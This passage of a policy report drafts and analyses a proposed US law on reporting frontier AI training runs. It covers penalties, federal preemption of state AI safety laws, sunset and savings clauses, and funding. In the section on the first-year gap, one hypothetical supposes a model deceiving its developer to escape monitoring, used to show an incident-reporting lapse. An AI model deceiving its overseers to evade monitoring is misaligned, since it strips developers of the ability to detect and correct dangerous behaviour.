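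Congress can also reduce penalties for companies that report themselves. Since the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find their own violations, report them within a few weeks and fix them. The law has to deny the reduction to companies that already know of an investigation, or they could hide a training run and report it only when investigators were close.

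### Penalty clauses for the sample statute

The following text would go after the severability clause.

> (m) PENALTIES. (1) A person that fails to file a report or answer a question as this section requires, or knowingly files a false report, is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 for each day until the person complies. Each report counts as one violation, however many items it omits.
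>
> (2) If the person knew that this section required an opening report and began the run without filing it on time, the court may instead impose a penalty of up to twice the market cost of the computing used in the run.
>
> (3) The court may not impose a penalty for an error that the person made in good faith from complete records and corrected within 15 days after discovering it. The court shall reduce a penalty by at least three-quarters if the person disclosed the violation to the Secretary before learning of any inquiry into it.
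>
> (4) The Attorney General may sue in a United States district court for a penalty or an injunction. If the Attorney General does not sue within 45 days after the Secretary refers a violation, the Secretary may do so. The Secretary may issue a subpoena for records about a suspected violation.
>
> (n) STATE SUITS. (1) A State attorney general may sue for the same relief beginning 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. The State need not register or wait for a regulation, and shall keep half of any penalty it wins.
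>
> (2) The Attorney General may join the suit. A suit by the United States does not bar or stay a State's suit, but a court may combine them and may not impose two penalties for one violation. A settlement by the United States ends a State's claim only if the court, after hearing the State, finds that the settlement is adequate.
>
> (3) Each January, the Comptroller General shall send every State attorney general the names of the persons that filed reports in the previous year, and nothing else from the reports.
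>
> (o) WORKERS. (1) No person may dismiss, threaten or otherwise punish an employee, contractor or former worker for telling a manager, the Secretary, the Comptroller General, a State attorney general or Congress about conduct that the worker reasonably believes violates this section.
>
> (2) A worker may sue in a United States district court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. No agreement may waive this right. A worker whose information leads to a penalty shall receive 10 to 30 percent of it.

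Paragraph (m)(1) makes a missing report a continuing violation until the company files it. Federal penalty suits must usually be brought within five years of the violation, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the five years run from the date of a fraud even if the agency discovers it later. Because the violation continues, a company that never reports a run can't avoid a suit by waiting five years, although each suit can seek penalties only for the previous five years. Five years of penalties at the daily maximum would total about $1.8 billion, but a judge would almost certainly impose less.

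Giving the states half the penalty helps pay for their cases. It also strengthens their standing to sue, because a state that receives part of the money has a direct stake in the outcome. The list in paragraph (n)(3) comes from the Comptroller General, who already receives a copy of every report.

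## State laws and the preemption clause

The sample statute lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal duty, but it doesn't settle whether states may have their own reporting laws. Congress can settle that with a preemption clause, which sets out which state laws the federal one displaces. The clause matters for durability because state laws don't depend on the president or on federal spending bills, so they may be the only reporting rules left if the federal government abandons its program.

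### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. In California, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the framework must cover the company's internal governance, incident response plan and protection of unreleased weights. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

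SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's law starts a year later. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and under the state's default rule for bills passed in May, it would take effect on January 1, 2027. The other differences listed in the table are from comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
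| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, by default |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to add detail by regulation | Very little | Yes | None stated |

These laws are modest, and CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those that matched what companies already did became law. None of the three laws requires reports on training runs or computing clusters, so the sample statute would duplicate almost nothing in them.

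To avoid duplicate paperwork, SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting law that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply by following the federal law. If the federal government later weakened that law, the office would have to withdraw the designation, and developers would again have to follow the state's reporting rules.

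### Four ways to treat state laws

When a federal law sets a ceiling, states can't demand more, whether or not the federal agency does its job. In 2004, for example, the federal regulator of national banks declared that many state laws against predatory lending didn't apply to those banks, which left states able to do little about the banks' lending. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state law. Economists dispute how much the 2004 decision contributed to the crisis, since many of the worst loans came from lenders that the agency didn't regulate.

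A federal floor lets states set stricter requirements. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and about 30 states now require a higher one, so workers there didn't have to wait for Congress.

Congress can also put an expiry date on a ceiling, but that doesn't guarantee that states will get their power back. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

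The remaining design is a ceiling that limits state laws only while the federal program operates. Under the 1970 workplace safety law, a state can regulate a hazard if no federal standard on it is in effect. Under a 2016 law on toxic chemicals, states generally can't impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the Environmental Protection Agency studies it, but they can if the agency misses its deadline.

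The table shows what law would remain under each design if the federal program failed while the statute stayed on the books.

| Design | The agency repeals its rules | Congress provides no money | The administration doesn't enforce the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Only the duties in the statute's own words | Those duties, but nobody to read the reports | Federal duties that only states can enforce, if the statute lets them sue |
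| Floor | The statute's duties and all state laws | The statute's duties and working state laws | The statute's duties and working state laws |
| Ceiling with an expiry date | As for a ceiling until the date, then state laws too | The same | The same |
| Ceiling that holds only while the program operates | The statute's duties and state laws | The statute's duties and state laws | The same, once a court finds that the program has stopped |

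If Congress repealed the whole statute, its ceiling on state laws would end too, and the old state laws would probably take effect again without state legislatures having to pass them again. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy law had only suspended Louisiana's older insolvency law, which came back into force when Congress repealed the federal law in 1878.

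However, only existing state laws can revive. Legislators have little reason to pass laws that can't take effect, and a state office with nothing to enforce will lose its staff. After ten years under a ceiling, states could have neither laws nor enforcement staff left, even if Congress then removed the ceiling.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, section 9, is a ceiling without an expiry date. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it covers three subjects:

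- transparency about risk, meaning anything a developer must disclose to a state, the public or anyone else about its management of catastrophic risks, its tests for them, or a model's capabilities or training where these bear on such risks;
- outside audits and verification of a developer's work on catastrophic risks, including any related duty to register or get approval in connection with developing a model;
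- reports to a government body about safety or security incidents, and about "other events" in training or release that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

No state may "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Section 9 exempts four kinds of state law: general laws that don't target AI developers; laws on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they place no duties on developers about building or releasing models; laws protecting minors; and rules for states' own purchases and use of AI. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it could probably go ahead.

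The ceiling could remove state duties that the federal duties don't replace. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue might have spent $800 million on AI over three years, including one training run above 10^26 operations. SB 53 would require it to publish a safety framework. Because it has spent less than $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier, which has no framework duty. If section 9 displaced SB 53, the developer would have no framework duty at all.

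The wording on incidents is also too broad, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" with no minimum size for the model or the harm. If a state required the maker of a diagnostic AI to report each case in which its model injured a patient, Section 9 could displace that law without putting a federal duty in its place. A court might read the subsection more narrowly because its heading mentions "frontier AI". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

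### What "new" means

The bill doesn't define "new", and at least three readings are possible:

- New in time. States couldn't pass further laws on the three subjects, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive, because they came first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the framework as taking precedence over "new state laws", which fits this reading.
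- New compared with federal law. States could enforce duties that match the federal ones, such as publishing a framework, but nothing beyond them.
- New compared with ordinary law. Any duty that a developer has only because of a state AI law would be "new", so most of what the three laws require would go.

The sponsors evidently didn't intend the first reading. In its summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan says section 9 is "aimed at" state frontier-safety statutes and names all three. But a summary isn't law, and several Supreme Court justices give such documents little or no weight. Either California or a developer could win a dispute over the section. California would argue that the word "new" must exclude something, most naturally laws already in force. The developer would answer that a ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, makes most sense if it covers existing ones.

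Congress could settle whether older state laws survive by putting a cutoff date in the statute. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes exempted taxes that states were already enforcing before October 1 of that year. Congress could also use a date to preempt the older laws.

### The gap in the first year

Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. The federal duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register would begin a year later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and displaced the three state laws, developers would have no legal duty to maintain a published framework until March 1, 2028. Most would probably keep theirs online anyway, but California could no longer penalize a company for violating its own framework.

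Incident reporting would also lapse. Suppose that on April 1, 2027, a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under current state law, the developer would have to report this to New York and Illinois by April 4 and to California by April 16. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could argue that it did not have to report until the Commerce Department opened its channel for incident reports. Once in operation, the federal law would be an improvement, since it also covers thefts of model weights that injure nobody.

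The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI makes a similar objection about audits because it expects the market for licensed assessors to take years to develop. Congress could easily solve both problems by preempting each state duty only on the day the matching federal duty begins.

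### Whether a state reporting law would survive

Section 9 would almost certainly preempt a state law requiring training-run reports. Such a law would make developers disclose facts about training so that a state could monitor catastrophic risks, which falls within the first subject. It would also count as "new" under all three readings, since it would be later than the federal law, go beyond it, and create a duty that ordinary law doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would therefore stop every state from requiring training-run reports without requiring any itself.

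It is less clear whether section 9 would preempt a state law on reporting computing clusters. Suppose New York required the owner of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second to report the cluster's address, owner, chip count and maximum speed to the state. These are facts about a building and its equipment, while section 9 is about models, and the owner might not be an "artificial intelligence developer". But the bill applies that term to any entity that trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, and most companies with large clusters do both. These companies would argue that the state wanted the report in order to watch for dangerous training.

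New York would have a better chance in court if it required reports from every data center that drew more than, say, 100 megawatts, whatever its computers did, and gave the reports to its energy regulator, because that would be a general law that doesn't target AI developers. The law would lose much of this advantage if the reports also had to list customers that had rented enough capacity for a reportable training run, or if it included findings about weapons and catastrophic risk. Such findings help a federal statute in court, but here they would help a developer challenging the law.

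### Preemption in the rival bills

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws more broadly, but for only three years. It covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. According to Bullock, no existing preemption law uses that phrase, and courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to let California regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

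The sponsors meant to replace some state laws and remove others. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the three frontier laws as ones to "federalize" and two other California laws as ones to preempt, wholly or in part. Those two are AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated media. The draft offered only voluntary standards in place of the watermarking rule.

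DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with its preemption of state laws. If Congress had not acted, the state laws would have returned the day the federal duties ended. The July bill made both the duties and the preemption permanent. This makes the federal duties more durable, but state laws would no longer automatically replace them if they ended.

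Narrowing the preemption clause won the bill more support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. A narrower clause displaces fewer state laws, but it doesn't address what happens on the subjects it still covers if the federal program stops.

In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override would expire or depend on the federal program. An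 outline from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would also displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, and would have regular reports sent to the Department of Homeland Security.

Two later proposals move toward a floor: Trahan's November 2026 summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, outlined by Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R).

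A federal floor also needs careful wording. If the text preserved only "more stringent" state laws, a developer could argue that California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is less stringent than a federal 72-hour deadline, and that the federal law displaces it. A court can also find a conflict that Congress never mentioned. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a state lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because the suit would have frustrated a federal plan to phase airbags in gradually.

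### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws indirectly. He directed the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Attorney General did so in January 2026. He directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

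A standard from that commission would be a weak substitute for a statute. Congress has never clearly given the commission power over AI developers, and under *Loper Bright* a court wouldn't defer to the commission's view that it has that power. Even if a court upheld the standard, a later commission could repeal it.

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Colorado then replaced the law with a less demanding one, SB 189. The episode shows that a federal lawsuit can add to the pressure on a legislature, but it did not resolve any legal questions about frontier safety laws. In a separate xAI lawsuit, a federal judge declined in March 2026 to block California's AB 2013.

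Until Congress legislates, a suit against SB 53 would face difficulties. The task force could argue that California is regulating companies outside its borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farms in other states, because the law treated in-state and out-of-state producers alike. The task force would have a better argument under the First Amendment, at least against the duty to publish risk assessments. A federal ceiling on reporting requirements would override any stricter parts of SB 53 without a suit.

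### The arguments for and against one national rule

According to the December order, having 50 different regulatory regimes is hardest on start-ups. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard that displaces state laws imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their powers over fraud, consumer protection, child safety and their own use of AI, Government Technology reports. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal one.

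The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak so far for frontier safety laws, because the three that exist are very similar and bind a handful of rich companies that can meet the strictest deadline. The complaint is stronger for laws such as AB 2013, which applies to developers of any size, and it would be stronger for training-run reports if many states required them, because each state might count operations differently. That risk is a good reason for Congress to write a counting rule that states can copy, but not much of a reason to forbid states to ask for the count.

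State officials from both parties say they acted because Congress hadn't. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and 17 Republican governors objected the following month. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The officials mainly argued that the ban would leave residents unprotected, and that argument applies equally to preemption by a federal program that is never carried out.

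Bullock is more sympathetic to a federal takeover. He argues that no state has the expertise to run a complex audit system for national companies, and that the federal government needs to start building that capacity now. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state laws on audits, transparency and incidents only if it enacts robust federal rules on the same subjects. He mainly worries that broader preemption could lock in a framework designed in 2026 while the technology gets more dangerous, because federal laws have been much harder to pass than state ones. He later called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though a flawed one.

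ARI would go further in its principles for federal legislation, allowing preemption only if the federal framework meets a list of minimum conditions. It would then limit preemption to the specific function Congress has taken over. It also criticizes the FRONTIER Act's ceiling for never expiring.

These positions differ in how well they protect against a later administration that is hostile to the law. The White House's and OpenAI's proposals, as described, would leave companies with a single set of federal duties and no state laws as a backup. Bullock's one-to-one rule has the same weakness, because it compares the federal and state laws on the day Congress votes, and the federal program could weaken afterward. ARI's minimum conditions would secure a better federal law in exchange for preemption, and an expiry date would eventually return the subject to the states. The attorneys general's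 position, which amounts to accepting a federal floor at most, protects best because no federal official could suspend the state laws.

Trahan and Obernolte wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a framework must be "durable enough to survive" changes in Congress and administrations. Trahan's office presented enforcement by state attorneys general as the safeguard, so that the federal government wouldn't be "a single point of failure". That helps if federal prosecutors won't sue, but several of the FRONTIER Act's duties might never begin without action by the Commerce Department, and states can't enforce duties that never begin. The sample statute's duties take effect without agency action, so a ceiling on state law would do less damage there, but it would still prevent states from filling gaps as the technology changed.

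A floor is politically difficult because many Republicans and AI companies want a federal bill to preempt state laws, and a floor gives them little reason to support the bill. It also gives companies no stake in the federal program. A ceiling that applies only while the program operates would give them one, because a company that dislikes dealing with several states would want Congress to fund the federal office and the Secretary to run it.

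### Two clauses for the sample statute

The simplest choice is a floor:

> (p) STATE LAW. (1) This section displaces a State law only if a person cannot comply with both. A difference in deadlines, thresholds or contents is not by itself a conflict.
>
> (2) A State may accept proof that a person filed a report under this section in place of a report under its own law.

If the bill can't pass without a ceiling, Congress could use this version instead:

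> (p) STATE LAW. (1) No State may enforce a law that requires a report on a training run or cluster while the Federal program is operating. A State may enact such a law at any time. (2) The Federal program is operating if no law forbids the Secretary to spend money on it and, in the past 12 months, the Secretary has published the numbers of reports received, reports found to be late or missing, and questions sent under subsection (j)(3). (3) If the Federal program stops operating for 90 days, each State law that paragraph (1) suspended becomes enforceable without re-enactment and remains so for at least two years.

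Paragraph (1) of the second version forbids states only to enforce their laws, whereas section 9 also forbids them to adopt any, so under the second version a state could still pass a standby law. The narrower wording also avoids an argument based on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. A court would probably read section 9 as giving developers a right rather than giving legislatures an order, but the risk is unnecessary.

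In a suit by a state, the judge would decide whether the program was operating. The Comptroller General could supply evidence but shouldn't decide, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom only Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The two-year minimum keeps the Secretary from stopping state enforcement by publishing one late report.

The second version protects less well than the floor against a Secretary who does the bare minimum. Such a Secretary could keep the ceiling in place indefinitely by publishing three small numbers every year while ignoring the reports. Congress could add conditions, such as a minimum number of staff, but each one would give companies and states something else to fight over in court.

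## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

The sample statute has no end date, though regulations that change its threshold are limited to three years. Some of the members of Congress needed to pass it will probably want a sunset clause, which ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless Congress renews it.

### Why legislators want expiry dates

The best argument for an expiry date in an AI law is that the technology changes quickly. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a developer in 2032 could use about 4 × 10^23 operations to match a 2027 model trained with 10^26. By then, Congress might want companies to report something else entirely.

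Some members also distrust permanent regulation. Repeal usually needs sixty votes in the Senate, so a useless law can survive for decades if few people care enough to end it. With a sunset, the law's supporters have to find the votes again.

Sunsets are also useful in bargaining. Sponsors of the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons accepted a ten-year limit to help it pass, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

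The drawback of a sunset is that anyone who can block a bill can end the law by preventing its renewal. Forty-one senators, a president with a veto or sometimes a single committee chair can do this.

### The cyber information-sharing act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they voluntarily share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the federal government. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown.

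A stopgap spending law revived the cyber information-sharing law on November 12. The law lapsed again for a few days when that stopgap ran out on January 30, 2026, and Congress then extended it to September 30. The next stopgap moved the date to December 11, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the cyber information-sharing law itself, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the corresponding Senate committee, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November 2026, business groups asked Congress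 to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense authorization bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries asking (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

Companies mostly kept sharing threat information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for companies, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

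That experience is a poor guide to mandatory reporting. Companies share threat data partly because they get useful data back, so they had a reason to continue without the law. Developers get nothing back for filing training-run reports, so they would not have that reason to continue.

A closer comparison is the program that required chemical plants to tell CISA which dangerous substances they held. It expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected. After that, CISA could no longer demand reports or inspect plants, and two years later Congress still hadn't revived the program.

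### The Defense Production Act

BIS's power to survey industry, which it used for the 2024 AI questionnaire, also has an expiry date. The power comes from the Defense Production Act, most of which has had an expiry date since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals, about one every 17 months.

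The Act lapsed alongside the cyber law on September 30, 2025, so for six weeks BIS had no power under it to send a new mandatory survey. The stopgap law of November 12 revived the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*. By the following summer the expiry date was September 30, 2026. A new stopgap also moved that date to December 11, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the new stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it became law on September 2. In early December 2026, the survey power had days left unless Congress acted again.

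H.R. 7688 would give the Defense Production Act a longer renewal, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The history of the Defense Production Act gives some support to both sides of the argument over expiry dates. In 1953 Congress let four of the Act's seven original powers lapse, including those to seize property and to control prices and wages. Congress also often uses renewal bills to make other changes (Congressional Research Service, 2026). H.R. 7688, for example, would limit the president's power to put government orders ahead of other customers' to times of declared emergency or disaster.

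In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. They did so despite the Act's dozens of expiry dates. Expiry dates seem to work well when Congress already wants a power to end, but much less well at restraining a power it keeps renewing.

### What expiry costs a reporting system

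The 2025 lapse lasted 42 days, longer than the 35-day training run in the earlier examples. If the sample statute had lapsed on the same dates, the opening report for a run planned to start on November 1 would have come due on October 2, when no law required it. Unless the renewal law filled the gap, the government might never have heard about the run. Anyone counting runs later couldn't tell whether companies had trained fewer models that autumn or had only stopped reporting them.

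Enforcement weakens before the law expires. The sample statute gives companies 30 days to answer the Secretary's questions, so a company could ignore any it received in the law's last month. An agency that needs the industry's support for renewal has a reason to enforce the law less strictly, and companies can offer that support in exchange for a higher reporting threshold. Staff start looking for other jobs, and officials are reluctant to buy a secure filing system for a program with eight months left.

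A law with a short sunset can expire before its program begins. If Congress had set the 2022 cyber incident act to expire after four years, the act would have ended in March 2026, before any private company had to report under it.

### Reviews that leave the duty in force

Congress can schedule a second look at a law without ending it. The table compares the main ways with a general sunset.

| Tool | If nobody acts by the date | Use in the FRONTIER Act |
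|---|---|---|
| Required agency review | The rules stay as they are | Coverage thresholds every two years; safety-framework rules every year |
| Report by GAO, Congress's auditor | The law stays as it is | Every year, on the market for outside assessors |
| Expiry of a single power or order | Only that power or order ends | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days |
| Guaranteed vote in Congress | The law stays as it is | None |
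| General sunset | The whole law ends | None |

An agency review's value depends on the agency's interest in it. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to publish the threshold review but not the yearly review of the framework rules, so Congress might never learn that an Under Secretary had skipped the yearly one. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on safety incidents, starting by January 1, 2028, but that report would contain only anonymized totals and summaries.

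GAO is better placed to criticize, but it can't make Congress act on its findings. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes a GAO report in which experts asked for a long-term renewal of the 2015 act. The report didn't mention that the law had already lapsed twice or would expire again within weeks.

The FRONTIER Act sets expiry dates for its emergency orders. A provisional order restricting a model lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it without limit, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Expiry suits these orders because they can keep a company's main product off the market, the evidence behind them can quickly become outdated, and one official can renew them in days, whereas renewing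 a statute takes both chambers of Congress and the president.

A guaranteed vote would force Congress to reconsider the law while leaving it in force if the vote failed. For example, Congress could guarantee a floor vote on any bill to amend or end the reporting duty if a member introduces it within 60 days of the Comptroller General's estimate, which is due every two years. Ending the duty would still take an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an executive action alone.

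A law can require Congress to hold scheduled reviews, but each chamber controls its own procedure and can set the requirement aside. A 1976 law requires both chambers to consider, every six months, whether to end each national emergency. Neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019.

### A reporting law that expires on March 1, 2032

Suppose Congress enacted the sample statute on March 1, 2027, and added one sentence: "This section shall cease to have effect on March 1, 2032." A developer carries out a training run from January 20 to February 24, 2032. It plans another for March 15 but fails to file the opening report for that run, which was due on February 14. The table shows what the expiry would change and what Congress could preserve with a savings clause, which keeps parts of an expired law in force for matters that arose before it expired.

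| Matter open on March 1, 2032 | With the one-sentence sunset | With a savings clause |
|---|---|---|
| Closing report for the January run, due March 25 | The company need not file it | The company must file it |
| Missing opening report for the March run | Daily penalties stop after 15 days, at no more than $15 million | Daily penalties continue until the company files |
| Penalty suit that began in 2031 | Continues | Continues |
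| Chip logs from a run in 2031 | The company may delete them | The company must keep them for the full five years |
| Reports in Commerce's files | Lose their blanket exemption from public records requests | Stay exempt |
| Engineer dismissed on March 10 for reporting a violation in January | Probably can't sue under this law | Can sue |

Even without a savings clause, the 2031 penalty suit survives under a general federal law, section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, the end of a temporary statute doesn't cancel penalties or liabilities already incurred, unless the statute provides otherwise. But the section doesn't extend the statute's duties, so a court might impose the $15 million penalty and still refuse to order the company to file the missing report. The larger penalty in the sample statute, up to twice the cost of the computing, would not apply to the March run,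 because the company would start that run after the law had ended.

The loss of confidentiality could do more harm than the missing reports. On March 2, a journalist or a foreign government using a front company could ask Commerce for five years of filings, including the addresses of data centers and the measures protecting model weights. Commerce could still withhold trade secrets and classified material under the Freedom of Information Act's ordinary exemptions, but it would have to justify withholding each document, perhaps in court. Companies that had filed on a promise of secrecy would have reason to distrust the next one.

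Congress avoided much of this problem in the 2015 cyber act, which continues to apply to information that companies shared before it expired. The following text does the same for training-run reports and would go after the clause on state law:

> (q) EXPIRY. (1) The duties to file opening reports and cluster reports end on March 1, 2032, except for reports due before that date.
>
> (2) The rest of this section continues to apply to each run and cluster for which a report was due before that date. A person shall still file closing reports, correct errors, answer questions and keep records. Penalties continue to accrue, and a suit may begin after that date.
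>
> (3) The exemption from disclosure, the ban on publishing reports and the protection of workers do not expire.
>
> (4) If Congress restores a duty that ended under paragraph (1), a person that began a covered training run while the duty was not in effect shall report it within 30 days after the duty is restored.

Paragraph (1) ends only the duty to file on new runs and clusters. Paragraph (4) is meant to keep short lapses, like those of 2025 and 2026, from leaving permanent gaps in the record. It calls for a late report but doesn't penalize anyone for not reporting while no law applied. If the statute includes the ceiling on state reporting laws, the ceiling would end for new runs on the same day, and states could enforce their own laws on those runs.

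### Whether to accept a sunset

Supporters of a reporting law should take the case for a sunset seriously, because they can't know in 2027 whether operation counts will still be useful in 2032, and Congress may leave a badly designed permanent law uncorrected for years. A deadline at least gives Congress a set time to revisit the subject. Daniel, for example, wanted a medium-term renewal of the 2015 act so that lawmakers would have time to update its definitions for AI. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was similarly cautious, limiting federal duties to three years.

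For a law that only requires reporting, though, permanence is the better default, because the law would be only a small nuisance if it outlived its usefulness. If each of the 520 reports a year estimated earlier took 20 hours, the whole industry would spend 10,400 hours a year on them, about the work of five full-time employees. Letting the law lapse while it was still useful could leave the most dangerous run of the year unreported. Licensing and emergency powers do more harm when they go wrong, so an expiry date on those is worth the trouble.

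Opponents could fairly reply that small duties tend to grow. To address this, the law could make any regulation that adds to the contents of a report expire after five years unless the Secretary reissues it. The short list in the statute would stay in force.

If the bill can't pass without a general sunset, the sponsors should usually accept one, since five years of reports are better than none. They should then insist on the savings clause and choose the expiry date carefully. The 2015 cyber act and the Defense Production Act both expire when government funding does, so they can lapse in a shutdown, but their renewals also go into spending bills that Congress has to pass. The chemical program expired in July, when no such bill was due, and wasn't renewed. This is only one case, but it suggests that September 30, 2032, would be a safer date than March 1.

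## Funding limits and congressional disapproval of rules

A reporting law with no expiry date can still stop working. Congress can forbid the agency to spend money on the program, a president can hold the money back, and a new Congress can cancel the agency's regulations by simple majority if the president agrees. Each of these steps is easier than repealing the law and would leave the duty to report in the US Code.

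### Authorized money and appropriated money

Congress pays for most programs in two steps. The law that creates a program often authorizes a yearly sum, which is little more than the sponsors' recommendation to later Congresses. The agency can't spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation, a law that lets the agency draw money from the Treasury for a stated purpose. The CAISI bill authorizes $20 million a year but doesn't appropriate it.

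A reporting program is cheap enough to avoid much of this problem. Twenty people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 2 percent of BIS's 2026 budget. Most of that budget is a lump sum for all of BIS's work, so a willing Secretary could pay for the program without a separate line in the spending law. The law needs protection against a Secretary who is unwilling to run the program, or a Congress that forbids spending on it.

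### The rider on manure reports

An appropriations rider is a sentence in a spending law that bars an agency from using money for a named purpose. One rider has blocked a federal reporting rule for 17 years.

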